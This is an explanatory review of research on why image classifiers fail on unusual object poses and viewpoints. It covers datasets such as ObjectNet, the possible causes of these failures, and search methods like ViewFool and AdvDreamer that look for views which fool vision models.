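For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. An app specified the object and randomly chose one of four rooms, the object's orientation and the camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). The phone's screen showed a box with labelled faces in the required orientation, and the person lined up the object with it. The app never showed an example of the object, so that people would not look for a typical one.

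Nearly 6,000 people sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000 after checking them by hand. The team most often rejected photographs because people without the right object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The collection covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

Barbu and colleagues then tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The loss was about the same when any of a classifier's five highest-scoring labels counted as correct. Newer classifiers did better on both collections, but the gap did not close. Seven people named the objects in the scenes correctly about 95% of the time.

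People matched the requested orientations only to within about 20 degrees, and they propped up or held objects that wouldn't stay in place when turned. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, objected that propping and holding objects introduces its own bias, and that the collection lacks heavy clutter and objects that hide one another. The collection also has no cars, because the team chose only household objects that people could move safely.

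#### How much is due to orientation?

To separate the causes, Barbu and colleagues compared the accuracy of ResNet-152, one of the six classifiers, across settings. They ranked the rooms from best to worst for each class, then averaged the rankings over all classes. Accuracy was 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The same procedure gave a gap of 20 points for the object's orientation and 15 for the camera angle. These gaps are between extremes, so they are not shares of the total loss. When the team kept only the better settings, accuracy returned to nearly the ImageNet level.

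The method exaggerates the gaps because it ranks settings by their scores, which are partly luck. Each shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. Even if the room had no effect, a classifier that is right 29% of the time, as ResNet-152 was, would score about 15 points higher on a class in the best of the four rooms than in the worst, on average. The actual effect of luck is somewhat smaller, because many classes were much easier or harder than that, and chance moves their scores less. Even so, much of the observed 15-point gap between rooms could be luck. The gap for orientation is harder to judge, since the photographs were spread over many more orientations and some classes lacked some of them. The return to ImageNet-level accuracy has the same weakness, as it depends on choosing the settings after seeing the scores.

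Another test gives better evidence that the difficulty lies in the variety of the photographs and not simply in their unfamiliar style. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight examples per class, and to 50% with 64. On eleven other collections, eight examples per class had typically added about 37 points.

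#### Cropping the photographs

ImageNet photographs often show one object in close-up, while ObjectNet photographs may show a whole corner of a kitchen. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that Barbu and colleagues had mixed up two tasks, finding an object and naming it. He drew boxes by hand around the objects in the 18,574 photographs from the classes the two datasets share, and gave the classifiers only the part of each photograph inside the box.

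Accuracy rose to 10 to 15 points above the published scores. One classifier's accuracy on bananas, for instance, rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. When Borji ran both the full photographs and the boxes through his own software, the improvement was 20 to 30 points. His scores on the full photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he classified each picture only once instead of combining the answers for several altered copies. Adding the full 30 points to the published scores would still leave a gap of at least 15 points, and adding the smaller improvement of 10 to 15 points would leave a gap of 25 to 35.

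Borji also found photographs with wrong labels and others showing objects that he thought people would struggle to recognize, such as a printer in dim light or a shovel mostly hidden by a hand. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from the photographs and their labels rather than from the classifiers.

One thing is missing from his comparison. Close cropping might raise scores on ImageNet as well, in which case it would close less of the gap than it seems to. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, provide figures for both collections. They zoomed and cropped each photograph in 324 different ways, and counted it as correct if the classifier gave the right label for any of them:

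| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard crop | 75.75% | 36.18% | 40 points |
| Best of 324 crops | 96.78% | 76.83% | 20 points |

Cropping improved accuracy on both collections, but about twice as much on ObjectNet, and it halved the gap between them. The second row is an upper limit that no working system would reach, because a working system wouldn't know which crop is best and 324 attempts allow many correct answers by chance. Still, the result agrees with Borji's. Perhaps half of the ObjectNet loss comes from how the photographs frame the object, and the rest from other differences, including orientation, camera angle and unusual examples of the object.

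For a car, the half due to framing is a real problem too, since nobody draws a box around the object first.

### One rotation at a time

Abbas and Deny went back to rendered pictures so they could change only the orientation. They tested about 30 3D objects and kept the 17 that ResNet-50 classified correctly at least 90% of the time in near-upright poses. These included a fire engine, a tank, a rocking chair and an airliner. The researchers kept each object centred at a fixed distance and showed it against two suitable photographic backgrounds and a plain grey one.

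The test pictures show each object turned about one axis at a time, in steps of two degrees. Rotations that produce only ordinary views were left out. For example, a truck that turns on its wheels looks normal from every side, so it was only tipped over, in three different ways. The set contains 27,540 pictures, and the 1,683 within 10 degrees of upright served as the baseline.

The 38 networks lost an average of 29.5 points of accuracy between the near-upright pictures and the rest. The smallest loss was 14.5 points, for a large network trained on 300 million photographs with the Noisy Student method, and the largest was 45.5. All the networks did worst when the object was about 90 degrees from upright and improved as it approached 180. A truck tipped forward 90 degrees may show the camera mostly its roof or underside, while at 180 degrees its front or back is visible again, upside down.

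Even the best network made mistakes that Abbas and Deny thought a person would avoid. When objects were turned 90 degrees, it labeled a tank as a shield, and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine. Abbas and Deny based this judgment on looking at the pictures themselves and did not test other people.

The 29.5-point loss is much smaller than the 76 to 80 points lost in the random-pose test. The networks were mostly newer and better, but the test was also milder because it changed only one angle and kept the object large and central. When Abbas and Deny turned objects about all three axes and also made them smaller, the weakest network lost 78.2 points.

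The selection of objects may have made the loss look larger than it would be for an average object, because accuracy can drop further for an object that a network recognises almost perfectly when upright than for one it often gets wrong. The thousands of pictures also show only 17 objects, with one 3D model for each kind, and another 17 could have given a rather different average.

### Walking around real objects

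Abbas and Deny then ran the same networks on frames from CO3D (Common Objects in 3D), a collection of videos that people filmed while walking in a full circle around an object. They removed videos whose objects did not match the ImageNet category, such as sofas labeled as benches, and then used 1,000 frames from each of ten categories, including benches, bicycles, toasters, bananas and parking meters.

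Image classifiers' accuracy on the videos was on average only 5.2 points lower than on photographs of the same categories in ImageNetV2, where most objects appear in their usual pose. Four networks trained on very large datasets were nearly as accurate on the videos as on the photographs.

The simplest explanation for the difference between 29.5 and 5.2 points is that the objects in the videos stayed upright. Someone who walks around a bench sees its front, sides and back, but not its underside. Abbas and Deny suggest that the people filming did not explore all the unusual views a renderer can produce. Results from Alcorn and colleagues support this explanation. The ordinary views in their study also showed upright objects from all sides, and Inception-v3 scored slightly higher on them than on ImageNet photographs.

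The use of renders instead of real pictures does not explain the losses well, because the networks recognised the near-upright renders more easily than ImageNet photographs, and real photographs in ObjectNet also caused large losses. The choice of objects probably contributed. A banana or a head of broccoli has no firm upright position, so it is likely to appear at many angles in the training photographs, whereas tanks and fire engines nearly always stand on the ground.

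The 5.2-point loss also depends on the baseline. Abbas and Deny preferred ImageNetV2 because engineers have tuned their networks to the original ImageNet for years. But the networks scored 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, so a comparison with the original would have given a loss of almost 16 points. ImageNetV2 also has only about ten photographs per category, or roughly 100 for the ten categories, so a score can easily be four points off by chance. Averaging over 38 networks does not remove this error, because all were tested on the same photographs. The result is good evidence that networks lose much less accuracy when the viewer walks around an upright object than when the object is tipped over, but the exact figure is uncertain.

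### The studies compared

The losses in the table have different baselines, so their order is more reliable than the differences between them. Only the third row measures the effect of orientation alone. The ObjectNet losses also reflect framing, background and unusual examples, and the random-pose loss also reflects changes in distance and position.

| Study | What varied | Images | Loss in percentage points |
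|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | all three angles, position and distance | 3 million renders of each of 30 objects | 80 for the median object, 76 on average |
| Barbu and colleagues | orientation, camera angle, room and example of the object | 50,000 photographs, about 18,600 of them in shared classes | 40 to 45; about 25 to 35 after Borji cropped them |
| Abbas and Deny, rendered objects | one angle at a time | 27,540 renders of 17 objects | 29.5 on average, from 14.5 to 45.5 |
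| Abbas and Deny, real objects | the side from which the camera sees the object | about 10,000 video frames in 10 categories | 5.2 on average |

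## Why do networks fail on views that people recognise?

Networks lose the most accuracy when an object is tipped over, a position that few photographs show. Controlled experiments confirm that missing training views cause failures, but adding those views does not prevent every failure. Convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, gives less protection against movement than one might expect. The background can also raise or lower accuracy. Less evidence supports explanations based on texture or on people's ability to rotate objects mentally.

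### Missing views in the training photographs

People photograph a bus from the pavement, and hardly ever from underneath. Alcorn and colleagues checked whether the poses that fooled Inception-v3 were missing from ImageNet. For each pose, they searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same kind of object for the five most similar, comparing images by the outputs of one of AlexNet's last layers. Even these looked mostly unlike the misclassified poses.

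The search result is weak evidence because AlexNet itself fails on nearly all of these poses. Its descriptions might not match a photograph of an overturned bus with a rendering of one. Even a perfect search would show only that failures are correlated with missing views.

Testing for a cause requires controlling which views go into the training set. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) did this with several image datasets. One contained photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, seen from six directions, and another contained rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle. The researchers arranged each dataset as a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each view, and reserved one cell in every row and column for testing. A network might train on a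 Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and then have to identify a Thunderbird from the side.

The team trained networks on more of the remaining cells while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. The networks did much better on the unseen pairs, although their accuracy on new pictures from the trained cells fell somewhat. Performance on the unseen pairs also improved in a control experiment that began with the views closest to the missing one and added increasingly distant ones, which suggests that more cells help not only because some of them lie close to the missing view.

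These networks had to name both the object and the view. Two separate networks, one for each task, did far better on unseen pairs than one network with shared layers, even when the pair had an eighth as many units. To find out why, Madan and colleagues gave each unit in the last convolutional layer a specialisation score:

Γ = √(S × I), with S = (a − b) / (a + b) and I = 1 − (h − l)

Here a is the unit's average activity for the category it responds to most, b is its average for the other categories, and h and l are its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across all views. Suppose a unit averages 0.9 for Thunderbirds and 0.1 for other cars, and varies between 0.8 and 1.0 as the Thunderbird turns. S, I and the score are then all 0.8. Units that respond to a view regardless of category are scored the same way. The typical score and the accuracy on unseen pairs both rose with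 the variety of training views, and both were higher in the separate networks. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that specialised units cause the better recognition.

### Why experience with one object may not help with another

A child who has handled many toys but only seen wardrobes upright can probably recognise one lying on its side. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether ordinary networks can similarly transfer what they learn about rotation from some objects to others. They made eight copies of each handwritten digit, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, then trained networks on every orientation of nine digits and all but the upright orientation of the tenth. All three types of network did much worse on the missing upright digit than on new examples of the orientations they had trained on. Training for more than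 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but rotating the digits in smaller steps did.

Perin and Deny explain this using a theory of networks with infinitely many units per layer. Such a network classifies a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures. It can recognise an upright 5 if the picture is closer to slightly tilted 5s than to other digits. With eight orientations the nearest 5s are 45 degrees away, while with 36 they would be 10 degrees away. The network doesn't learn a general rule about rotation from the other nine digits. The theory also predicted the behaviour of ordinary, finite networks on the digits.

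This seems to conflict with the control experiment, in which adding distant views helped. The added views may have helped by removing a false clue. If a training set shows the Thunderbird only from the front, a network can treat any front view as evidence for a Thunderbird. Neither study isolated this effect.

### Failures that remain when training covers every view

Networks often fail even when trained evenly on all views, so missing views can't be the whole explanation. In the study with half a million evenly sampled renders, Madan and colleagues measured accuracies of only 58% to 82% on new pictures of the training objects, depending on the network. In over 71% of cases, a search starting from a correctly classified picture found an error after changing the camera's position by an average of only 1.83%. Lighting changes averaging 6.52% produced an error in 42% of cases.

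The team argues that when many features of a scene can vary, most pictures lie close to the boundary between two categories, so even a large training set leaves much of the boundary poorly covered. They examined the boundary directly only in their simpler test with random points, so their explanation is still an inference for pictures of objects.

Differences between existing networks also suggest that training matters more than design. *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks* (Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on objects from 16 categories, rotated in depth. The learning objective, such as predicting human labels or learning without labels, explained about 20% of the variation in accuracy between networks. The number of training images explained about 15% and network size about 5%. Whether a network used convolution made little difference.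 These are associations, because the study compared networks that others had already trained. Most networks also made similar errors, possibly because many had trained on the same photographs.

### Convolution, invariance and equivariance

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. Each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge or, in later layers, a wheel, and produces a feature map that records where the pattern occurs.

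A network f is invariant to a change T of its input x if its output stays the same, so that f(T(x)) = f(x). It is equivariant if its output changes in a predictable way, so that f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is a known change to the output. If a bus moves ten pixels to the right, the label "bus" should stay the same, while an equivariant map of its wheels moves with it. The sum of the map's values is invariant because it doesn't depend on where the wheels are.

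This should make a convolutional classifier tolerant of sideways shifts. In practice most networks keep only some of the positions in each map, to save computation. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show what goes wrong with a filter that responds only when a part is exactly centred. In this example, the network keeps every second value, starting with the first:

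```
                  full map          kept values   total
part at first     0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0   0 0 1 0       1
one pixel right   0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0   0 0 0 0       0
```

A one-pixel shift makes the part disappear. A filter with a broader response would avoid this, because the part would still appear in neighbouring values. In InceptionResNetV2, the reductions in resolution multiply to a factor of 60 in each direction, so the network is exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600.

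Azulay and Weiss tested several networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Shifting an ordinary crop by one pixel changed ResNet-50's label in 6% or 14% of cases, depending on which published version they used. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed in 20% or 29% of cases. Labels based on a network's early layers changed less than 5% of the time, which supports the explanation that repeated downsampling within the network causes the changes. Training on shifted and resized crops made networks tolerant of such shifts and resizing only in pictures similar to the training photographs, so the bias in those photographs matters here too.

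Rotation in depth is harder because it exposes surfaces that the original image does not show. A person or a network has to infer the missing part from experience with similar objects. Convolution therefore has no built-in tolerance to it, although a network can learn some from examples.

However, hidden surfaces are probably not the main difficulty for most networks. Turning an object within the image plane hides nothing, yet Abbas and Deny found it almost as harmful as turning it in depth. Ordinary convolution has no built-in tolerance of this rotation, since a filter for horizontal edges does not respond to vertical ones. The best networks performed better with rotation in the plane than in depth, but some of them, the Noisy Student networks, had been trained on rotated pictures.

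Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, looked for information about pose inside vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches. For each task they made 20,000 pairs of pictures, showing either the same object from two angles or an object and its mirror image. They trained a small classifier to use the output of a single layer to tell the two cases apart. The classifier could not do this from a completely invariant output, which would contain no information about orientation.

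The middle layers generally gave better results than the last ones. Networks trained only to predict category labels did worse than CLIP, which learns from captions, and the DINO networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures. Mason and colleagues suggest that training on labels encourages a network to discard pose. When block figures could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 network had any success, and only around layer 18. A bus should get the same label from every side, so discarding pose is not necessarily a fault. But the failures on unusual poses show that classifiers can lose pose information without becoming invariant to pose.

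### Background and texture as shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that often accompanies the right label in training photographs but does not reliably identify the object. For example, a road makes the label "bus" more likely. To measure the effect of the background, Abbas and Deny compared results from rotating only the object within the image plane with results from rotating the whole picture. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the best networks did better when it rotated with the object.

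Abbas and Deny conclude that weaker networks benefit from familiar, upright background features, while the best ones do worse when the object and background don't match. Two more tests support this. Turning only the background lowered the weaker networks' accuracy, and removing natural backgrounds improved accuracy on unusual poses only for the best networks. Training on rotated pictures might explain why the Noisy Student networks do better when object and background match, but it doesn't explain the same effect in SWAG, another of the best networks, which was not trained on such pictures.

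An overturned lorry on an ordinary road does not match its background, so the scene may still mislead a network that is better overall. But the background cannot be the main cause of the failures, because networks also fail on unusual poses against plain backgrounds.

Texture is a more doubtful explanation, though many researchers have thought that convolutional networks rely on surface texture, such as fur, more than on shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape. Modern training and newer designs reduced this reliance substantially. Texture also fits the pose failures poorly, since a tank's paint looks much the same at any angle. Reliance on local shape fits them better, because turning an object hides some parts and changes the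 outline of others, but this link is a conjecture.

### How errors combine

Real scenes often contain several changes at once, such as an overturned vehicle that is also far away and badly lit. Abbas and Deny propose multiplying the accuracy under each change. If a network is right 80% of the time when only orientation changes, 70% when only size changes and 90% when only light changes, the prediction for all three together is

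0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

or about 50%. They tested this product model on two changes, rotation about all three axes and a change of size. It predicted the combined accuracy well for most of their networks. The best network was still right 75% of the time. If the rule also holds for longer lists, ten changes that each leave 95% accuracy would together leave about 60%.

The model treats failures under different changes as independent, which would be wrong if the same objects were difficult under every change. In the example, accuracy would be 70% if every object missed because of orientation or light was also missed because of size, and 40% if the three groups of failures did not overlap.

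Changes can also interact. A network might recognise a distant bus by its row of windows and a nearby overturned bus by its axles, but miss a distant overturned bus because the axles are too small to make out. Accuracy could then fall below 40%, because the combination causes errors that neither change causes alone.

Errors on unchanged pictures can also make the predicted accuracy too low. If a network is right 90% of the time on unchanged pictures, it would also score 90% under each of three harmless changes and under all three together, but multiplying the three separate scores would predict 73% for the combination. Abbas and Deny reduced this problem by choosing objects that ResNet-50 recognised well when upright.

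### People and networks on unfamiliar shapes

People might recognise an overturned bus because they know buses well, or because they are good at working out 3D shape. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called MOCHI, which helps to separate these abilities by including invented shapes as well as everyday objects. The test uses over 2,000 sets of three pictures. In each set, two pictures show one object from different views and the third shows another object. The task is to find the odd one out or the matching pair.

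More than 500 people averaged 78 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The best network, DINOv2-Giant, scored 44, or about 63% correct where guessing would give 33%. It had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest DINOv2 network tested, but scored only about 12 points higher. People took longer on the sets where the networks did badly, whereas a network does the same amount of computation for every picture. This suggests that extra processing helps people, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

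A newer network has matched people on this test. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, which learns to predict depth and camera position from several pictures of the same scene. VGGT scored 83.0 and people 78.9, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2-Large, which supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5. Without training VGGT on the task, the team gave it the pictures in pairs and picked the odd one out by finding the picture whose pairs gave the lowest confidence in the depth estimates.

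The result suggests that learning from separate photographs limits what a network learns about 3D shape. It does not isolate that cause, because VGGT also processes pictures together and was trained with depth measurements. Three other networks trained on several views of each scene did not reach the human score. The method used to get an answer from a network also affects its score. DINOv2-Large had scored 40 in the 2024 study, which used a small trained classifier to compare its outputs.

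Multi-view training does not always carry over to new kinds of object. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested networks trained this way on cars, planes and chairs, leaving each category out of training in turn. The networks did not match people on the categories left out of their training.

### Mental rotation

Abbas and Deny suggest that people recognise unusual poses with the help of recurrent processing, in which the brain feeds results back for further work, whereas a standard classifier makes a single pass. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits evidence that people need more time for unusual views. In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of block figures and asked whether they were the same shape or mirror images. The average response time grew in proportion to the angle between the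 figures, as if people were turning one of them in their minds. People also take longer to name everyday objects that are further from upright, and their advantage over networks shrinks when they see a picture only briefly.

*A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that can take several steps before answering. The first part turns a picture into an equivariant 3D representation, which the network can rotate. The second describes the figure as a sequence of directions from block to block. The third compares two descriptions and either gives an answer or triggers another rotation. The network was 96% accurate on new figures, compared with 91% for people who could not turn the figures by hand.

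Ordinary single-pass networks learned the training figures almost perfectly and could handle new figures turned only within the image plane, but they fell to chance, about 50%, on new figures turned in depth. The full system also failed without its 3D representation. But when Khazoum and colleagues removed the repeated rotations and trained the last part to answer directly, the system was 97% accurate. For this task, it needed the 3D representation but not the step-by-step rotation. The test used only figures made of ten cubes, turned about a vertical axis, so it is weak evidence of how people recognise an overturned bus.

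*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) treats mental rotation as a demanding test for vision-language models, because it is hard to do by reasoning in words. These models can struggle to rotate even a flat picture. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked them what a picture of text would say after a half turn. Many could read both the original and the rotated picture when shown them, but their accuracy was close to zero when they had to predict the rotated text from the original. This weakness in predicting rotations does not necessarily explain errors in naming an object that is already upside down.

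## How are the most damaging poses and viewpoints found?

Researchers use trial and error to find which views of an object, such as a particular bus, a given network will get wrong. Knowing why networks fail on unfamiliar views is not enough to predict these specific failures. The searches usually use software that can show the object in thousands of poses, and they differ in how they choose the next pose and how they make the image. How the image is made matters a great deal, because the network may be reacting to a flaw in the image instead of to the pose.

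### The search loop

Most searches repeat four steps:

1. Choose one or more poses within an allowed range.
2. Make a picture of the object in each pose.
3. Run the network on the pictures and record how badly it does.
4. Keep the poses that did worst and use them to choose the next ones.

The aim is to find the pose w* that maximises the network's error:

w* = arg max L(f(R(w)), y), for w within the allowed range

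R(w) is the image of the object in pose w, f is the network and y is the correct label. The loss L measures the network's error. It is usually −ln p, where p is the network's confidence score for the correct label. If that score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The loss is more useful to a search than the predicted label alone because it rises as the network approaches a mistake, before the predicted label changes.

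In a targeted search, Alcorn and colleagues picked a wrong label, such as "school bus" for a fire truck, and looked for the pose that gave that label the highest score.

### When random poses are enough

Random search skips the fourth step and draws each pose independently. If a share q of the allowed poses causes an error, the chance of finding at least one such pose in n random tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, if 5% of poses cause an error, the chance of finding one in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

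| Share of poses that fail | Chance that 50 tries find one | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

Fifty tries are more than enough to find a common failure but are unlikely to find a rare one. In Alcorn's random-pose test, the network failed on the typical object in about 97% of poses, so a single try would usually have been enough.

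Testing every pose on a regular grid is rarely practical. Ten values for each of the six pose parameters would require a million images. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, needed about 15 seconds to render one detailed scene, so rendering a million such scenes one after another would take about 174 days.

### Estimated gradients

A search can also work out which way to turn the object. Suppose a bus has a yaw of 40 degrees. If the correct label scores 0.82 at 39.5 degrees and 0.78 at 40.5 degrees, the loss rises by 0.05 over that one degree, so the search should turn the bus further in the same direction. Doing this for every pose number gives the gradient, a list of slopes:

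slope for wᵢ = [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h

Here h is a small step. This method, called finite differences, needs only the network's output, not access to its internals.

Alcorn and colleagues compared this method with random search. For each of their 30 objects, they took the 50 most common wrong labels from random testing and tried 50 times to produce each one. The random search first tried ten poses at each of 30 depths, then concentrated on the two most promising depths. The gradient searches started from the best pose found by the same kind of first pass.

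| Method | Attempts that produced the chosen wrong label | Typical highest score for that label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

All the figures are medians. The differentiable renderer computes gradients directly from the rendering process, which should be more efficient, but its gradients were noisy. It also rendered objects and lighting somewhat differently, so Alcorn and colleagues did not treat its result as directly comparable.

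The gap between 78% and 92% probably overstates the advantage of finite differences. Each method had 100 steps, but each step used one picture in random search and 18 in finite differences. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its sine and cosine, which gave nine numbers to vary in two directions each. With 18 times as many pictures, random search might have closed much of the gap. However, the targets were labels that random search had already found, which favoured random search.

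A gradient-based search can also end at a minor peak in the loss when a much higher one lies elsewhere. When Alcorn and colleagues varied the fire truck's pitch and roll, its predicted label changed abruptly and repeatedly, so the loss had many such peaks.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search works with a group of poses. The most common version, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws a batch of poses from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the highest loss and moves the centre of the distribution to their average. It also widens the distribution in directions that have raised the loss. If the highest-loss poses all combine a steep pitch with a short distance, the next batch will contain more poses that do.

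Madan and colleagues used CMA-ES to find the errors described earlier, which lay very close to correctly classified views. They chose it partly because, in the simpler test with random points, it found errors when each point had only 20 coordinates, whereas an earlier gradient method needed more than 60. However, Alcorn's results show that estimated gradients can work with as few as nine numbers to vary.

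The same test showed how much a result can depend on the particular network. Madan and colleagues repeated the search several times on one network that had become unusually robust and, on average, found a nearby error for 14% of correctly classified points. When they trained new networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the figure rose to 99%. If image networks behave the same way, engineers would need to repeat the search each time they retrain one.

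A single worst pose is also hard to reproduce with a real camera, so some searches look for a region of bad poses. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a search that adjusts the corners of a box in the space of viewpoints to find boxes where a network is reliably right or wrong. Later searches represent the region as a probability distribution.

### From 3D models to controlled scenes

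Alcorn and colleagues bought their 3D models because most free ones had poor surface textures. To check how realistic the renders were, they matched 56 photographs with renders of the same kind of object in the same pose and against the same background. Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same label in 71% of the pairs, so the labels differed in 29% even though the pose was the same.

3DB, a system built by Leclerc and colleagues, renders scenes from 3D objects and backgrounds that the tester supplies. The tester selects changes to combine, such as rotation, zoom or a new texture, and sets a rule for choosing which combinations to render. Leclerc and colleagues mainly measured average-case accuracy, but a tester can add a search for the worst case.

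Varying several factors together exposed failures that testing each one separately would miss. ResNet-18, a small classifier, usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in front of one sunlit mountain scene. The system also helped to explain why the classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that it relied on seeing coffee in the mug, as in many ImageNet photographs. They filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted label stayed the same for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee.

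Leclerc and colleagues then tested whether the failures also occurred outside the simulation. They made a digital copy of a real room and, for each object, selected five renders that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They recreated these scenes in the room, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera view to help them line up the object. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the render or wrong on both. Chance would give 50%, because half of the renders were failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

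### ViewFool: scenes rebuilt from many photographs

Most real objects have no ready-made 3D model. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) reconstructed each object from about 100 pictures using a neural radiance field, a network that learns the colour and density at each point of a scene. To draw a new view, the software follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving less weight to points that lie behind something dense.

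Their search looks for a distribution p of viewpoints that maximises

average of L(f(R(w)), y) over p + λ × H(p)

H is the entropy, which increases as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets the weight given to it. Without the entropy term, the search would narrow towards a single viewpoint that a photographer might never match exactly. Calculating exact gradients for a 400 × 400 pixel image would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory, so Dong and colleagues estimated them from batches of 50 sampled viewpoints over 100 rounds.

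The first test used 100 synthetic objects, so that each rebuilt version could be compared with the original 3D model. ResNet-50 was right on about 81% of ordinary views and failed on 54% of random viewpoints. At the centre of the distribution the search found, it failed on 98% of the rebuilt objects and 91% of the originals. These last two rates fell to 96% and 87% with λ set to zero, so allowing for some spread made the errors slightly more reliable.

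The 54% for random viewpoints is an average, while the 98% is the result of a search through about 5,000 pictures per object. The worst of 5,000 random viewpoints would probably have fooled the network on nearly every object too. The experiment shows that damaging viewpoints exist for most objects, but not that this search finds them faster than random sampling.

Dong and colleagues also filmed eight physical objects from around the damaging viewpoint, taking 100 frames of each. ResNet-50 misclassified every frame of four objects, including a school bus and a keyboard, and at least 81% of the frames of another three. It classified the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame, as its round shape would suggest.

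Finally, they assembled ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 rendered images from viewpoints that had fooled ResNet-50. None of 40 classifiers reached 50% accuracy on it, although most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* points out two weaknesses of the search. It uses a distribution with a single peak, so if it settles on a view from above, it misses other bad regions, such as a view from the back. It is also too slow to repeat throughout training.

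### AdvDreamer: one photograph

AdvDreamer, built by Ruan and colleagues, needs only one photograph of an object, so testers can use it when they don't have 100. It cuts the main object out of the photograph and fills the hole in the background with generated scenery. A separate network estimates the object's full 3D shape, including the sides not shown in the photograph. The system then moves the object and uses an image generator to put it back into the scene with suitable shadows.

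The search varies six numbers: yaw, pitch, roll, sideways shift, vertical shift and the object's scale. According to the supplement to the ICCV 2025 version of Ruan and colleagues' paper, yaw covers the full circle, but pitch covers only 40 degrees and roll only 20. The scale ranges from half to one and a half times the original.

Ruan and colleagues trained a network to score how natural a picture looks, to steer the search away from distorted objects and floating cars. The network rates visual realism and physical plausibility separately, each on a five-point scale. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, first scored the training pictures, and volunteers corrected its scores.

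The search uses CMA-ES. In each round, it samples a batch of settings and generates an image from each. From the ten images that most reduce the correct label's score, it keeps the five that look most natural and recentres the sampling distribution on their settings. Results stopped improving after about 15 rounds, which took about 16.5 minutes per photograph on one graphics card.

Ruan and colleagues started with 300 clear photographs from 30 categories for each task. They tested OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which labels a picture by matching it to captions such as "a photo of a fire truck". GPT-4o's workings are not public, so they searched for poses that fooled a version of CLIP and hoped that the same poses would fool GPT-4o.

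| Model and task | Original photographs | Random changes | Drawn from the distribution found | Centre of that distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming objects | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, describing pictures (score out of 30) | 25.0 | 19.1 | 17.7 | 16.1 |

OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to 18.0% at the worst setting, but only to 54.0% on pictures drawn from around it. The latter figure is only about nine points lower than for randomly drawn pictures. The worst settings therefore seem to cover small regions, and a passing camera would rarely land in one.

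The 62.6% is an average over ten random changes per photograph. Counting only the worst of the ten would give a lower figure and a fairer comparison with the 18.0%.

The search added little for GPT-4o, since random changes account for 19 of the 25 points it lost on questions. Part of that loss may not reflect errors by the model, because moving or turning an object can change the right answer to a question about the photograph.

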